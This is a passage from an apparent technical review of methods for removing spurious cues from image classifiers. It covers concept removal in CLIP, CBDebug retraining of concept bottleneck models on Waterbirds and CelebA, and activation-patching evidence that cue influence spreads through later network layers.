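Feature removal succeeds here. The concept directions are at right angles, so setting a coefficient to zero is essentially a projection applied to every image. P-ClArC also applies a projection to every image, and it badly damaged the networks trained on computer-generated birds. One likely reason for the difference is that those networks had learned to give the green box and a class of birds the same label, whereas CLIP was never trained on the Waterbirds labels. CLIP has no doubt seen many captioned pictures of ducks on water, but it has also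 had to match captions that mention only the duck or only the lake.

The method helped less on other data. On CelebA, with hair colour as the class and eyeglasses as the cue, worst-group accuracy rose from 74.2% to 75.1%, but rebuilding the embedding without removing anything alone gave 74.9%. On iWildCam, a collection of wildlife photographs with 182 classes, accuracy rose from 6.2% to 18.8%. But CLIP still correctly classified only 0.6% of each class's photographs on average, about what it would get by giving every photograph the same label (1/182, or 0.55%). The higher accuracy may only mean that CLIP predicted a common class more often.

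### Cues that return through other concepts

Removal can also fail because the remaining concepts still encode the cue. *Debugging Concept Bottleneck Models Through Removal and Retraining* (Enouen and Galhotra, 2025) studied this in concept bottleneck models, which score an image on a list of understandable concepts and then predict the class from those scores alone. An expert can read the list and delete concepts such as "beach" or "forest".

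They tested two such models. Post-hoc CBM uses CLIP to score 10 to 30 concepts described in words. PIP-Net learns 100 to 200 concepts itself, each represented by patches of training images. Six people went through the concepts and marked the spurious ones.

Enouen and Galhotra then retrained the models with a method they call CBDebug. It uses the scores of the deleted concepts to estimate how much of the cue each training image contains. Next, it trains a small classifier to distinguish the real pairs of cue scores and labels from pairs with shuffled labels. If η is the estimated probability that a pair comes from the shuffled data, the image gets the weight

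u = η / (1 − η)

If we detect the backgrounds in Waterbirds perfectly, we can calculate these weights from the group sizes. The training data has 56 waterbirds on land, but shuffling the labels would produce about 825, so each gets a weight of 825/56, or about 15. Shuffling would reduce the 1,057 waterbirds on water to about 288, so each gets a weight of 0.27. A few images with very large weights can make training unstable, so CBDebug also mixes pictures of the cue into images with low weights, without changing their labels.

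| Correction | Post-hoc CBM | PIP-Net |
|---|---|---|
| None | 25.8% | 71.9% |
| Removal only | 13.9% | 74.4% |
| Removal and ordinary retraining | 33.2% | 72.5% |
| Removal and reweighting | 55.6% | 74.2% |
| Removal and full CBDebug | 51.9% | 79.4% |

Removing background concepts without retraining nearly halved Post-hoc CBM's worst-group accuracy on Waterbirds. Enouen and Galhotra suspect that the model had relied so heavily on the background that its short list of concepts contained little else of use. After ordinary retraining, background concepts came back under other names. The original model had used "beach", "harbor" and "lake" for waterbirds, and the retrained one used "water". CBDebug mostly replaced the background concepts with others such as "duck-like body".

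CBDebug's gains are large but uneven. The standard deviation across the six sessions was 16.2 points for Post-hoc CBM and 4.3 for PIP-Net. When a language model marked the concepts for CelebA, CBDebug raised worst-group accuracy from 8.7% to 51.3% but lowered average accuracy from 76.2% to 68.7%, because accuracy fell in other groups.

The method also treats each concept as spurious for the whole task or not at all, so it cannot remove "stripes" for horses while keeping it for zebras.

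### Did the cues look like the classes?

In most of these datasets, the spurious cue doesn't look like the true class. A lake doesn't look like a duck, and a coloured calibration patch doesn't look much like a melanoma. Blond hair is part of the face that the network has to classify, but it doesn't look like another feature that indicates gender. The successes on these datasets are good evidence that one can separate a cue from a class when they look different, at least in a pretrained network. They are weak evidence that one can do so when the two look alike, as with the stripes on hurdles and zebras.

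Misleading text is closer to a cue that looks like the true class. The features that respond to "tiger" written on a photograph probably also respond to the print on a cardboard box or the title on a book jacket, which are legitimate evidence for some ImageNet classes. Joseph and colleagues don't report accuracy by class, so the loss in those classes could be much larger than the average of 0.7 points.

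In Waterbirds, some backgrounds may also resemble the birds in colour. After ordinary retraining, the main landbird concepts in Post-hoc CBM included "bamboo" and "green primary color". The second is meant to describe plumage, but CLIP scores it on the whole picture, so green leaves could raise the score too. This would be easy to check, because the bird photographs come from a collection labelled for plumage colour. One could remove the forest and bamboo directions from CLIP's embeddings, then compare how accuracy changes for green birds and for birds of other colours.

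### Cues that spread to the rest of the picture

One could also remove a cue by location if it looks like the class but appears elsewhere in the picture. Given an outline of the hurdle, a correction could replace the activations for that region and leave the zebra's unchanged, however similar their stripes are. A new preprint suggests that this works only in the earlier layers.

Wang and Lu (2026), in *Inference Dynamics*, run a network on two versions of an image, one with the cue and one without it. At a chosen layer they take the activations at the cue's location from the second run and insert them into the first. They then measure how much of the cue's effect on the class score disappears:

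W = (score with cue − score after replacement) / (score with cue − score without cue)

Suppose the class score is 10 with the cue and 6 without it. If a replacement in an early layer lowers the score to 6.4, it removes most of the cue's effect, and W = 3.6/4 = 0.9. If the same replacement in a late layer lowers the score only to 9.6, W = 0.1.

Wang and Lu also measure what share of the difference between the two runs still lies at the cue's location. As depth increases, this share falls first, while W stays high. At that point the cue's influence has begun to spread, but replacing its original region still removes most of it. Later W falls too and stays low, which they call "evidence lock-in". They tested this mainly on Waterbirds and UrbanCars, where the cues are the background and a second object, because the cue's location is known in both. Apparently no other group has replicated the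 results yet.

For vision transformers, part of this pattern follows from the design. Many of them predict the class from a single global token, a list of numbers that collects information from the whole picture. Wang and Lu count this token as outside the cue's region. Once the token contains information about the cue, replacing the activations at the cue's location can't remove it, and in the last layer, replacing them can't change the prediction. The result is more informative about convolutional networks that average over all locations at the end, because every location still contributes to their prediction.

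If the finding holds up, masking the cue in the input image would still work, but blanking the same region in a late layer would leave much of the cue's influence in place. The finding would also cast some doubt on heatmaps that take their locations from a late layer, as Grad-CAM's usually do, because a neuron could seem to respond to the bird when it was responding to information about the water that had spread to the bird's location.

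Chew and Wang's results with digits stacked on photographs suggest the opposite. In their network, most locations in the last convolutional layer still responded to either the digit or the object, but not both. Perhaps influence spreads less between two separate halves of a picture than between a bird and the background around it.

Wang and Lu claim only that the influence can no longer be removed from its original location. A correction that acts on the whole layer, such as Zhao and colleagues' removal of background concepts, might still work. But it would have to recognise the cue by its activations, so a hurdle that resembles a zebra would again be a problem.

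Their own remedy, Evidence Reset, acts before lock-in. One small added network selects which layer to correct for each image, and another reconstructs the activations at the cue's location from those around it. The method needs an outline of the cue for every image it corrects. If the cue is a hurdle beside a zebra, the correction could leave the zebra's stripes mostly intact. But for graffiti on a freight car or a watermark across a printed box, the outline would also cover part of the object, and the method would have to estimate what lies underneath.
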